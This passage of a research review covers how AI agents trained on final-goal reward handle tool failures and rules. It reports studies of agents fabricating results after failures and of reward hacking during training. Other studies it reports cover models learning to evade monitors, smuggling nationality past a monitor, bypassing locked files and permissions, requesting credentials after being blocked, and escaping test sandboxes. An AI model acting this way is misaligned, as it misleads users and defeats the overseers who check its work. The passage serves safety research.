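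These gains are weak evidence that final-goal reward alone works. Failed attempts earned up to 0.3 for completing some of the required actions, and without this partial credit 38% of the training tasks would have had no variation in reward. Plain GRPO without the notes had a 23.0% success rate under faults, compared with 23.2% for the starting model. The researchers also trained each model only once. On BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, the retail-trained agent without notes solved 15.0% of tasks instead of 13.5%, or three more out of 200.

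The test also leaves out actions that succeed but are reported as failures. When a tool reports an error in this test, the action never took place, so retrying is always safe. A real payment can time out after the bank has taken the money, and a retry then buys a second ticket. For agents that spend money or send messages, the designer should add failures of this kind and check whether the agent looks for an existing booking before it tries again.

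### Silent wrong results

A tool that returns wrong data without warning is much harder to handle. In a benchmark from June 2026, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, gave nine finished models 400 tasks with simulated tools. They made a chosen tool fail identically for every model, either once or permanently. The tool returned either an error message or a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. These are the average recovery rates when the prompt warned that tools might fail:

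| | Error message | Silent wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary failure | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent failure | 38.1% | 17.6% |

Silent failures lowered recovery by an average of 37 points. When these failures were temporary, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43.25% of tasks with the warning in its prompt and 6.75% without it. A designer who tests only with the warning may therefore overestimate how well the agent notices failures in ordinary use.

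Larger models were better at the tasks but only slightly better at recovering from failures. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success when tools worked, but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery. This is weak evidence of a trend, since there were only six models and they came from several companies, so they differed in more than size.

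*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, November 2026) examines what agents tell the user after a failure. Four finished agents were run on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. Across 2,100 runs with planned failures, the agents gave the right answer in 45.6%, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and asserted a wrong or unsupported result in 17.3%. The last figure ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

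The researchers call all these wrong assertions fabrication, but many were not pure invention. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent assumed they were complete, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Incomplete data led to a false answer in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% for denied permission.

To check that the returned data caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the failure at the same point and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs with a misleading partial result, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a refusal. They rarely checked suspicious data. In 554 of 609 runs with incomplete or garbled results, they repeated the tool call at most once.

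Telling the agents never to invent values reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. It didn't help with incomplete data, where the rate rose from 38% to 40%, presumably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing. Removing the agents' written reasoning raised the overall rate to 25.6%, so reasoning seems to give them a chance to notice missing data.

There is little evidence on whether training helps with silent failures. In the study by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, the starting model succeeded in 33.8% of attempts that contained a silent factual error. The recovery notes lowered this to 29.2%, while training and notes together raised it to 39.8%. The 39.8% figure comes from a single training run, and success doesn't prove that the agent noticed the false value.

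### Search agents facing their own wrong answers

The false information may also be the agent's own earlier answer. A search agent can then fail to find evidence against that answer, or find it and still keep the answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (November 2026) separated these two failures in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*. They had each model answer questions without documents, put its wrong answers back into the conversation as its own earlier statements, and then intervened at different stages.

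| Stage | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Show 20 results per search instead of 5 | Searches found 8.6 points more of the right documents, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points |
| Opening | Put a page with the answer first in the results | Agents opened a decisive source in 36% to 46% of attempts |
| Revising | Supply the evidence directly, with no searching | A confident wrong answer cost one model 16.1 points of accuracy and three others at most 2 |
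| Finishing | Supply the evidence and allow searching | One agent gave no answer in 19 of 51 attempts |

Nemotron-3-Nano was the model that had trouble revising, and its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 32.9 points. Another model, gpt-oss, lost 12.6 points, more often because it declined to answer than because it gave in.

Nemotron also had trouble finishing. It had the decisive passage from the start but often kept searching until it reached its 20-round limit, and then returned nothing. Such an agent needs to learn when to stop searching, since more evidence wouldn't help it.

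The tests of opening and finishing used only 25 or 26 questions per agent, so their results are rough. The wrong answers were also guesses made without research, and an agent may abandon a guess more readily than a conclusion it spent 30 steps reaching. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) describes a similar problem in scientific diagnosis, where agents usually found the decisive evidence but often failed to act on it.

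All of these models had already been trained. A designer could run the same interventions on an agent before and after training to see whether it has learned to search better or to revise its plans.

### Failures with no way round

If every site that sells the ticket is down, the booking agent can report this or invent a confirmation number. Both score 0 under final-goal reward if the checker catches the invented number, so the agent has no incentive to report the failure honestly. If the checker wrongly accepts one invented number in ten, inventing one earns more on average than telling the truth.

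Chen, Nguyen and colleagues included impossible tasks in training but gave no reward for stopping, because they worried that the agent would learn to give up too soon. During training, the share of attempts that the agent handed to a person rose from 23.7% to 33.3%. They treat this share only as a training diagnostic, since it doesn't separate justified handovers from premature ones. They left impossible tasks out of their main test because the benchmarks' checkers can't score a correct stop.

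One remedy is to reward stopping only on tasks that the designer has made impossible. If the agent believes that a task is impossible with probability b, and would otherwise complete it 60% of the time, the expected rewards are

- stopping: b × r
- continuing: (1 − b) × 0.6

where r is the reward for a correct stop. With r = 1, the agent does better to stop once b exceeds 37.5%. With r = 0.5, it should continue until b exceeds about 55%. A lower r suits tasks where giving up early is costly, and a higher r suits those where persistence can do damage. Either way, the agent earns nothing for abandoning a task that it could have completed.

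Tests of finished models suggest that agents are more likely to admit failure when they meet a clear refusal. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, agents admitted failure in 78.1% of runs when the operating system denied them permission to read a file. But whether an agent can work around a failure depends on what it is allowed to do. When the researchers let agents change the file permissions themselves, DeepSeek-V4's success on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The designer should decide before the test whether such a workaround counts as a recovery or a violation.

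### Training with unreliable tools and users

If an agent does badly on these tests, the designer can add similar failures to its training. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (May 2026) trained an agent with tools that returned errors, incomplete data or misleading results, and with simulated users who were vague or changed their minds. They began training without this noise. Once the agent's success rate with one type of noise came within 5 points of its rate without it, they made that type harsher and used it more often, in up to half of all attempts.

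They also calculated advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose the agent succeeds in 60% of clean attempts and 30% of noisy ones. The noisy attempts fall below the overall average of 45% as a group, so training against that average tends to penalize whatever the agent does after a fault. Comparing noisy attempts only with one another removes this penalty.

The next table shows success on three customer-service domains from AgentNoiseBench, which adds noise to existing tasks. Both kinds of training used GSPO, an algorithm related to GRPO.

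| Model and domain | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 24.1% | 31.8% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 23.0% | 32.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, telecom | 21.1% | 34.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 31.1% | 37.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 31.5% | 39.0% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, telecom | 26.5% | 39.3% | 43.4% |

The starting models and the algorithm are the same in this comparison, so the difference in scores can be attributed to the training method. Across these domains and three others, models trained with noise scored 1.3 to 7.0 points higher than models trained the ordinary way. Several of the same researchers built AgentNoiseBench, and its noise resembles the noise used in training, so the gain may be smaller for unfamiliar failures.

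Ordinary training usually brought a larger gain than the noise did, but plain GRPO brought none in the study by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues. It didn't improve success with working tools either, so the agent had apparently learned little. Chen, Cai and colleagues report gains on clean benchmarks as well, so some of the improvement they found under noise probably comes from greater skill at the tasks rather than better recovery.

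### New environments

An agent may also have learned habits that work only where it trained. To test this, Xi, Guo and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with GRPO in one of five environments, then compared the trained models with the starting models in all five (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, March 2026).

Within the same environment, skills carried over well to harder tasks. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on easy tasks first and then hard ones often worked best.

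The agents improved much less in environments where they had not trained. Scores there rose by an average of 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, compared with gains of 15 to 79 points in the training environments. Individual results varied widely. Training the larger model on SearchQA, a question-answering task with a search engine, raised its WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, while training it on BabyAI, a grid world, lowered the score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list.

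Recovery skills may be just as specific to an environment. In one example, an agent trained on SearchQA made its queries more specific after a poor result and found the answer. An agent trained on household tasks repeated nearly identical searches for the same question and failed. One example can't establish how common this is, but it shows why a recovery rate measured in one environment may not apply in another.

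Training in several environments helped. An agent trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft, a crafting game, scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 of an agent trained only there, and its WebShop score barely changed. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. But an added environment could do lasting harm to performance in an earlier one. Adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

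Liu, Guan and colleagues found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (January 2026) that training agents in one environment usually made them worse in others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested it in the other three, with three training runs for each result. When the model had first learned from demonstrations, its success rate fell in all twelve combinations of training and test environments. The table shows the average fall for each training environment, calculated from the published success rates, beside two properties of that environment.

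| Training environment | Average change elsewhere | Characters per state | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | −2.2 points | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | −3.7 points | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | −4.7 points | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | −6.7 points | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Liu, Guan and colleagues conclude that agents keep more of their general ability when they train on tasks that require sifting a lot of information and making long plans. Realism mattered less, since training on the abstract puzzle Sokoban harmed general ability less than training on ALFWorld's household tasks. These findings are not firmly established, because they rest on only four environments and the cutoff between categories is fine, with ALFWorld's 42.0 steps counted as medium and ScienceWorld's 43.5 as high.

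A direct test strengthens the case for information. In half the training attempts, the researchers added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw. Average success in other environments was higher in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 5.3 points. Adding such details is easy, but too many make the original task hard to learn.

Demonstrations before reinforcement learning made the agent less likely to forget environments that they covered but more likely to forget others. After WebShop training, success on Sokoban, which the demonstrations didn't include, fell by a relative 36% in the agent that had seen demonstrations and rose by 2% in the one that hadn't.

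The two studies may disagree because they started from different models. Liu, Guan and colleagues had already trained their starting models on some of the test environments, so later training could erase those skills. Xi and colleagues started from general-purpose models, which had fewer such skills to lose. Neither study measured recovery separately from overall success. Repeating the tests with failing tools in an environment the agent hasn't seen would measure whether recovery transfers.

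### Long sessions without a reset

Most benchmarks give the agent a clean start for every task, but a personal assistant may work for weeks with the same files and conversation. In *No Reset*, published on 30 November 2026, Froger, Bettini and colleagues ran existing tasks in sequence without clearing the agent's history. Sessions contained up to 20 tasks from GAIA2, which simulates a smartphone with email and contacts, or up to 40 software problems from SWE-Bench Pro. They also ran each task in a fresh session for comparison.

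Among finished models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed close to their usual average scores, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. Averages can hide a loss of reliability. GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of problems it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

An agent's early shortcut can also hurt its performance on later tasks. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, then reused it without checking whether there were more. On GAIA2, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. Such failures are silent, and a test that resets after every task would miss them.

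When the context window could hold a million tokens of the session instead of 200,000, all three models did worse on SWE-Bench Pro, and DeepSeek scored 15.1 points lower than in fresh sessions.

Froger and colleagues then trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, to work in long sessions. Their method, Seq-RL, starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, including earlier failures, and continues with six new tasks. The reward for each task is

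0.85 × its own score + 0.15 × the average score of the later tasks.

If the agent scores 1 on a task and the later tasks average 0.6, it receives a reward of 0.94. If it scores 1 but leaves behind a faulty script and the later tasks average 0.2, it receives 0.88. Each task's own score combines success with partial credit for the changes the agent made, so this isn't pure final-goal reward either.

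All the agents in this table trained on the same assistant tasks, with no software problems. The scores are for SWE-Bench Pro.

| Training | Fresh sessions | Long sessions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, no earlier history | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
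| Seq-RL | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Ordinary training on single tasks didn't help in long sessions, while Seq-RL removed most of the performance loss. However, training on single tasks with a long history attached worked almost as well. The main benefit of the six-task sequences was that the Seq-RL agent used 21% to 41% fewer output tokens across the three sets of tasks.

In long sessions, the Seq-RL agent also kept checking its work, spending an average of 2.7 turns per software problem on testing, compared with about 1.1 for the starting model and the agent trained on single tasks. The researchers tried the method on only one model. For a designer who lacks the resources to train on whole sequences, adding a long and imperfect history to ordinary training tasks looks like a good first step.

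## Checking for success by unintended or forbidden means

The tests described so far count how often an agent reaches its goal but don't check whether it used acceptable means. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 got past most file-permission failures once it could change the permissions itself. Changing them is a useful repair if the user allows it, but a breach otherwise. Final-goal reward is the same in both cases, so an agent that has learned to get around obstacles may treat rules the same way.

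### How a repair can become a violation

Suppose the payment page fails again and the booking agent moves to the railway's site, where the ordinary fares are selling out. The site also offers a cheap student fare, but the buyer must declare that the traveller is a student. The traveller isn't, but the agent declares it anyway and buys the ticket. The checking program finds a return ticket for less than 200 euros and gives a score of 1, as it would for an honest purchase.

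Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, describe such cases as a gap between two quantities:

Δ = r* − r̃,

where r* is the value of the result to the designer and r̃ is the reward in training. Reward hacking occurs when training favours behaviour that raises r̃ but lowers r*. Automatic checks of a final answer leave room for this, because sound work and a shortcut can get the same score.

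Training on final-goal reward alone favours whichever behaviour succeeds more often. If honest purchases succeed 60% of the time, false declarations succeed 90% of the time and the agent tries each equally often, the average is 75%. Under the GRPO formula, honest purchases then have an average advantage of −0.35 and false declarations +0.35, so training discourages the legitimate repair. If the checker catches a third of the false declarations and gives them a reward of 0, both behaviours average 60%, so it has to catch more than a third for training to favour honest purchases.

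The agent may also learn a broader habit of trying to get past any message that blocks it, if doing so has usually led to reward. This could include refusals, which reach the agent as text that follows an action, just as faults do. The incentive is greatest when no permitted route to the goal exists, because a violation can still earn 1 while stopping earns 0.

Training on final-goal reward reinforces a shortcut if the agent finds it and the checker misses it. Experiments would have to show whether the agent carries the habit over to new rules. A stricter test of the goal can expose an invented confirmation number, but it would still accept the student ticket, which is real even though it breaks a rule. Only a check that covers the rule itself would reject that ticket.

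### Reward hacking during training

Models can learn reward hacking without being prompted to do it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grading code had a loophole. On hard problems, where the model initially solved about 20%, it learned to exploit the loophole in all ten training runs. On easier problems, where it initially solved 49%, it did so in six of ten runs, and about 70 updates later on average. The easier problems gave the model more honest successes to learn from, which probably reduced the advantage of exploiting the loophole.

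The same model learned to agree with patients' wrong suggestions in a medical task, and to add false facts to biographies when the reward favoured detail. Each of the three tasks required only one response, so the results show how reward hacking starts but not how an agent behaves over many turns.

Hacking may also spread to other misbehaviour. Wong and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models went from simple hacks to more complex ones. They also cite Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, as evidence that reward-hacking models can become "emergently misaligned", meaning that they misbehave in ways that training did not directly reward. They say, however, that earlier experiments of this kind used prompts, extra training or length penalties to start the hacking. The Anthropic study is therefore evidence that hacking can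 spread, but not that it will in every agent trained on final results.

Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest as a mechanism that a model may learn to treat satisfying the evaluator as a task separate from the one it was given. That skill would be useful wherever an evaluator has weaknesses. In a September 2026 review of security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it was repairing or removing training environments that encourage misbehaviour.

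### Penalising hacks with a monitor

An obvious remedy is to have a monitor check for hacks during training and subtract a penalty from the reward when it finds one. Wong and colleagues tried two kinds of monitor on the programming task. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the other was a judge, a separate language model that reads the answer. With a simple penalty from either one, most training runs still ended in hacking.

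The monitors were quite accurate before training, but the model learned to produce hacks that they missed. This reduced one judge's accuracy by 43% in the runs the researchers examined. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in the training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A designer therefore can't assume that a second judge will detect hacks that the first has missed.

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as the real monitors, even though the real ones were equally or more accurate before training. The same distinction between random and systematic errors applies to a goal checker.

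The rewards show how accurate a monitor with random errors needs to be. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and a penalty cost 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the expected rewards are

- hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

if honest attempts succeed 35% of the time. More generally, with a success rate of p, honesty pays better when the monitor's accuracy exceeds 1 − p/2. That is 90% for problems the model solves 20% of the time, but only about 75% for those it solves 49% of the time. Easier problems thus allow for a worse monitor.

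Penalties also have to be the right size. Small or infrequent ones didn't stop the hacking, while large ones made avoiding the monitor a bigger part of what the model learned. When the penalty rose with the probe's score and was given double weight, 40% of runs ended up producing almost only wrong answers. Dropping flagged attempts from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the model from shifting its internal activity to evade the probe, but the model could still find hacks that the probe had never been able to recognise.

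Changes to the setup greatly reduced hacking in some tasks. In the biography task, a more capable judge, a lower alarm threshold and easier problems together reduced hacking by 86.2 percentage points compared with training without a monitor. An improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. In the medical task, improved monitors of both kinds reduced the rate by 22 to 23 points, to about the level of training without the loophole.

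The researchers knew about each loophole in advance and tested only one small model, which didn't write out its reasoning. The results therefore don't cover penalties on reasoning traces. Such penalties can teach a model to leave its intentions out of the traces.

### Approving each step before its result is known

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the reward for setting up a hack in advance, even if nobody can recognise the hack. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the ordinary objective, in which an agent chooses each action to maximise

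reward now + expected reward from all later steps.

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + the overseer's approval of this step.

The overseer, a person or another model, predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In ordinary training, the false student declaration earns credit from the later purchase. With MONA, it earns only the credit the overseer gives it, and an overseer who knows the traveller isn't a student will give it little. The overseer doesn't have to recognise every trick, because a step that is useful only as part of an obscure scheme looks pointless in advance and earns no approval.

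One test task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote the application to leave out the nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time, so an agent could gain by smuggling the nationality past the monitor.

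The agents trained in the ordinary way did this. They scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, and their performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. The MONA agents scored about as well as possible without the nationality, and changing it had no effect. The monitor's penalties didn't reveal this difference, because they were below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both kinds of agent. The result held across five training runs for each method.

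The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In another version, the researchers calculated the approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. The hidden use of nationality came back, because the first step could again earn reward by influencing the second.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies if the overseer fails to appreciate them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but proved brilliant. Similarly, an odd-looking step may be an agent's best way to recover from a mistake, but MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer could see its value. The method also needs an approval for every step, so it loses much of the simplicity of final-goal reward.

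MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. If the agent could declare student status and pay with one action, it would receive the reward for the purchase immediately. The programming hack in Wong and colleagues' study also fits in one response. Designers have to make steps small enough for an overseer to judge. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

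### Persisting after a block

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about what finished agents do when no permitted route is left. The study added twelve kinds of blocker to 102 solvable programming repairs, such as source code that the agent wasn't allowed to change. Some blockers cleared after a retry, some prevented only testing, and six required outside help. Eight models attempted the tasks, with up to 80 steps per attempt.

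For each blocker that needed outside help, the researchers defined in advance what an agent must see to know that it is stuck. For example, a denied edit and a failed permitted remedy may be enough together, but the denied edit alone is not. Agents gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6% of attempts involving these blockers, after an average of 7.5 steps, and then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls.

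Some of these calls were unsafe requests, which the researchers defined as requests meant to obtain credentials or weaken the tests. The count includes requests that the system refused. Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one unsafe request in 18.0% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 4.1% and Kimi K2.5 in 3.3%.

Every unsafe request came after the agent had sufficient evidence that it was blocked. That evidence usually arrived in the first tenth of the step budget, so the timing is not very surprising. It still shows that the agents weren't acting in ignorance of the block, and that a monitor could have stepped in before any of the requests.

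Chen, Zhao and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the task back to a person, with instructions on when to use it.

| After sufficient evidence of a block | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Attempts that ended within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Attempts that used up the step budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Attempts with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

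The agents could already end an attempt honestly without this tool, by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. The change gave them an explicit way to ask for help and instructions that approved of using it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions. Of the 29 attempts that still contained an unsafe request, 24 were by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 5 by Claude Haiku 4.5.

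Agents sometimes used the hand-back tool too soon. In ten attempts, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed back a task without a repair, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Tests of handing back should therefore include faults that clear, because otherwise an agent that gives up at every error will look safe.

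Other agents often ignored the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B used it in only 19.7% of the attempts that needed outside help. On a separate set of tasks, the researchers added a program that watched for signs of a block and reminded the agent to review what work was still possible. The agent then handed back 42.5% of blocked attempts, up from 16.3%. It could continue when a handover led to the blocker being removed, and its success on blocked tasks rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Its success on tasks without a blocker hardly changed.

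A handoff is useful only if the next person can continue the task. A model judge rated 74.1% of the agents' handoff messages as sufficient for that. Nearly all of them explained what was blocking the agent and what help it needed, but 35.7% described the agent's progress incompletely. The handoff form should therefore include what the agent has changed, what it has tested and what remains to be done.

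### Instructions to persist

Chen, Zhao and colleagues suspect that training for task completion makes agents persist, but they didn't vary the training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, used prompts to vary persistence directly. Their three tasks were impossible without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to reduce a record store to a size it could reach only by deleting records under a legal hold. The other two involved releasing software without the required approval and sharing data about customers whom a privacy policy excluded.

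In the persistent version, the prompt told the agent to finish the task, and the software repeated the request up to six times if the agent tried to stop. The researchers also simulated four kinds of user, who responded whenever the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop. Programs, rather than a language model, checked the final state for violations.

| Condition | Violations, three open-weight models | Violations, GPT-5.6 Luna |
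|---|---|---|
| No user, no added persistence | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| No user, told to persist | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Told to persist, silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Told to persist, user who agrees | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Told to persist, user who expresses trust | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Told to persist, user who asks for reasons | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Violations rose in all four models when they were told to persist. Only the instruction to persist differed between the first two conditions, so it caused the rise. On a separate set of difficult optimisation problems, the same instruction raised the share of attempts with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%. Designers therefore have a reason to encourage persistence, even though it leads to violations when a task is impossible.

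The effect of a questioning user is less clear. Most of the fall from 68.8% occurred with a silent user, perhaps because all the conditions with a user also included a pause for approval before the first change. In the open-weight models, the questioning user prevented only 8 more violations than the silent one in 144 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. The contrast with a user who expressed trust is much stronger. These users followed a script, so the experiment did not test how real users respond to repeated requests for permission.

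Asking the agent to keep notes on the basis for its decisions also helped. In the three models that Lee and colleagues tested, it lowered violations from 51.4% to 35.4% without any user, although one model didn't improve. These results may not hold for agents that learned persistence from reward. Lee and colleagues don't claim that persistence from prompts is the same as persistence from training.

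### Locked files and explicit rules

An agent may bypass a barrier because it mistakes the barrier for a fault. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested the distinction between barriers and faults as part of a study of overeagerness, which means going beyond what the user has authorised in order to help. They cut off 100 real programming sessions partway through and had a language model continue them by playing the user and writing the results of the agent's tool calls. They tested three agents in three situations per session, for 900 audits in total.

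In one situation, the agent needed to edit a locked file. The agents tried to get round the lock in 87% to 94% of audits. Lim and Neo then repeated the test with an explicit rule in the project's instructions against editing locked files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not try in any of their 100 audits. Kimi K3 still tried in 13, including cases where it had acknowledged the rule.

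For two of the three models, the high rate without a rule mostly reflected a misunderstanding of what was allowed. They treated an unexplained barrier as an obstacle but respected a stated rule. With no violations in 100 audits, their true violation rates could still be as high as about 3%. Kimi K3 behaved more like the agents people worry about, which treat rules as obstacles. Its developer, Moonshot AI, has reported that the model is excessively proactive and speculated that training on long tasks caused this.

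The other situations produced fewer violations. When users only asked questions, Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 audits and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15. The agents used a colleague's credentials in 1 to 6 of 100 audits, though in some of the 100 they never came across the credentials. A person who checked a sample of the judge's decisions on locked files agreed with all eight that could be decided. No real files were at risk, and the earlier parts of the sessions came from a different agent, which may have affected how the three models behaved.

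Agents also broke rules less often in the locked-file test than in the study by Lee and colleagues, where violations remained common even though the rules were documented. In that study, the agent could not reach the goal without breaking the rules, and the software kept prompting it to continue. In the locked-file test, an agent could sometimes put its changes elsewhere or explain the problem to the user. Stated rules therefore seem to work better when the agent has an acceptable alternative, though nobody has tested this by varying only the alternatives.

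### Rates in developers' own tests

Before releasing a model, developers also test whether it uses forbidden means. Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers reward hacking during training, impossible tasks and sandbox escapes, in which a model gets out of an isolated test environment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment remained low.

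Cheating can be common when a task has no honest solution. *Section 4a*, an online digest of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's rate of reward hacking on impossible programming problems was 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to hack. Claude Opus 4.6's rates were 45.0% and 37.5%. The instruction reduced hacking in both models but didn't eliminate it on these tasks, which could be completed only by cheating.

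Forbidden actions have also occurred outside such tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got round a restriction on data. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Incident reports show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens or which part of a model's training produced it.

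### Testing whether final-goal reward is the cause

None of these studies isolates final-goal reward as the cause of violations. The finished models had been through many kinds of training. Lee and colleagues used prompts to produce persistence. Wong and colleagues varied the monitor and the difficulty of the problems, but always rewarded the answer. The MONA experiments compared two training methods with the same rewards, but those rewards included scores for individual steps.

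A direct comparison would train copies of one starting model on the same tasks, with the same amount of computation. One copy would learn from final-goal reward alone. Another would imitate successful attempts that broke no rules. A third would learn from a final reward that also gave 0 for any violation and credit for a justified stop. The researchers would then test all the copies, and the starting model, on new tasks with three versions of the same barrier:

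- a fault that a retry or a permitted detour can overcome
- an explicit rule, with a permitted detour
- an explicit rule, with no permitted route to the goal

If final-goal reward teaches agents to treat rules as obstacles, the copy trained only on that reward should break more rules than the starting model and the imitator, including rules unlike any in its training. If the copy only gets better at overcoming faults, the worry is weaker for that kind of agent. The researchers should count violations as a share of the attempts that reach the barrier, because a more capable agent will reach more barriers and have more chances to break a rule.

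Violations can be rare, so the test may need to be large. Detecting a rise from 4% to 8% with 80% probability takes about 550 independent attempts per model. Each kind of training should also be repeated to show how much the results vary between runs. A designer who can't run the full comparison can still test the starting model and the trained model on the three versions of the barrier, and read a sample of the successful attempts as well as the failures.

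## Supervising an agent that changes its plan as it works

Tests before release can show how often an agent breaks rules, but someone still has to supervise it in use. Supervision is harder when the agent revises its plans, because the supervisor may have approved steps that the agent has since dropped from its plan.

Suppose the user asks the booking agent for a refundable return train ticket for under 200 euros. The agent proposes to buy the ticket on the travel site with the user's saved card, and the user approves the plan. The payment page then returns an error, and the agent's new plan is to use the railway's own site.

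### What an approved plan covers

Agents often depart from plans they have written themselves. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then act one step at a time, with the plan in their input but nothing to enforce it. A program checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the declared order, ignoring any extra actions in between. Depending on the model and the tasks, agents kept to the plan in 12.1% to 67.9% of attempts. These are the rates for one of the models, Qwen3.6-35B, by length of plan:

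| Tasks | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| WebArena (websites) | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% |

Part of the fall occurs because longer plans have more steps that can change. An agent with an 85% chance of keeping each step keeps all of a 5-step plan 44% of the time and all of a 9-step plan 23% of the time. The check also counts sensible revisions as departures, such as when the booking agent gives up on the broken payment page. The figures therefore don't measure how often agents misbehave, but they do show that a supervisor who approves a long plan can't count on the agent following it exactly.

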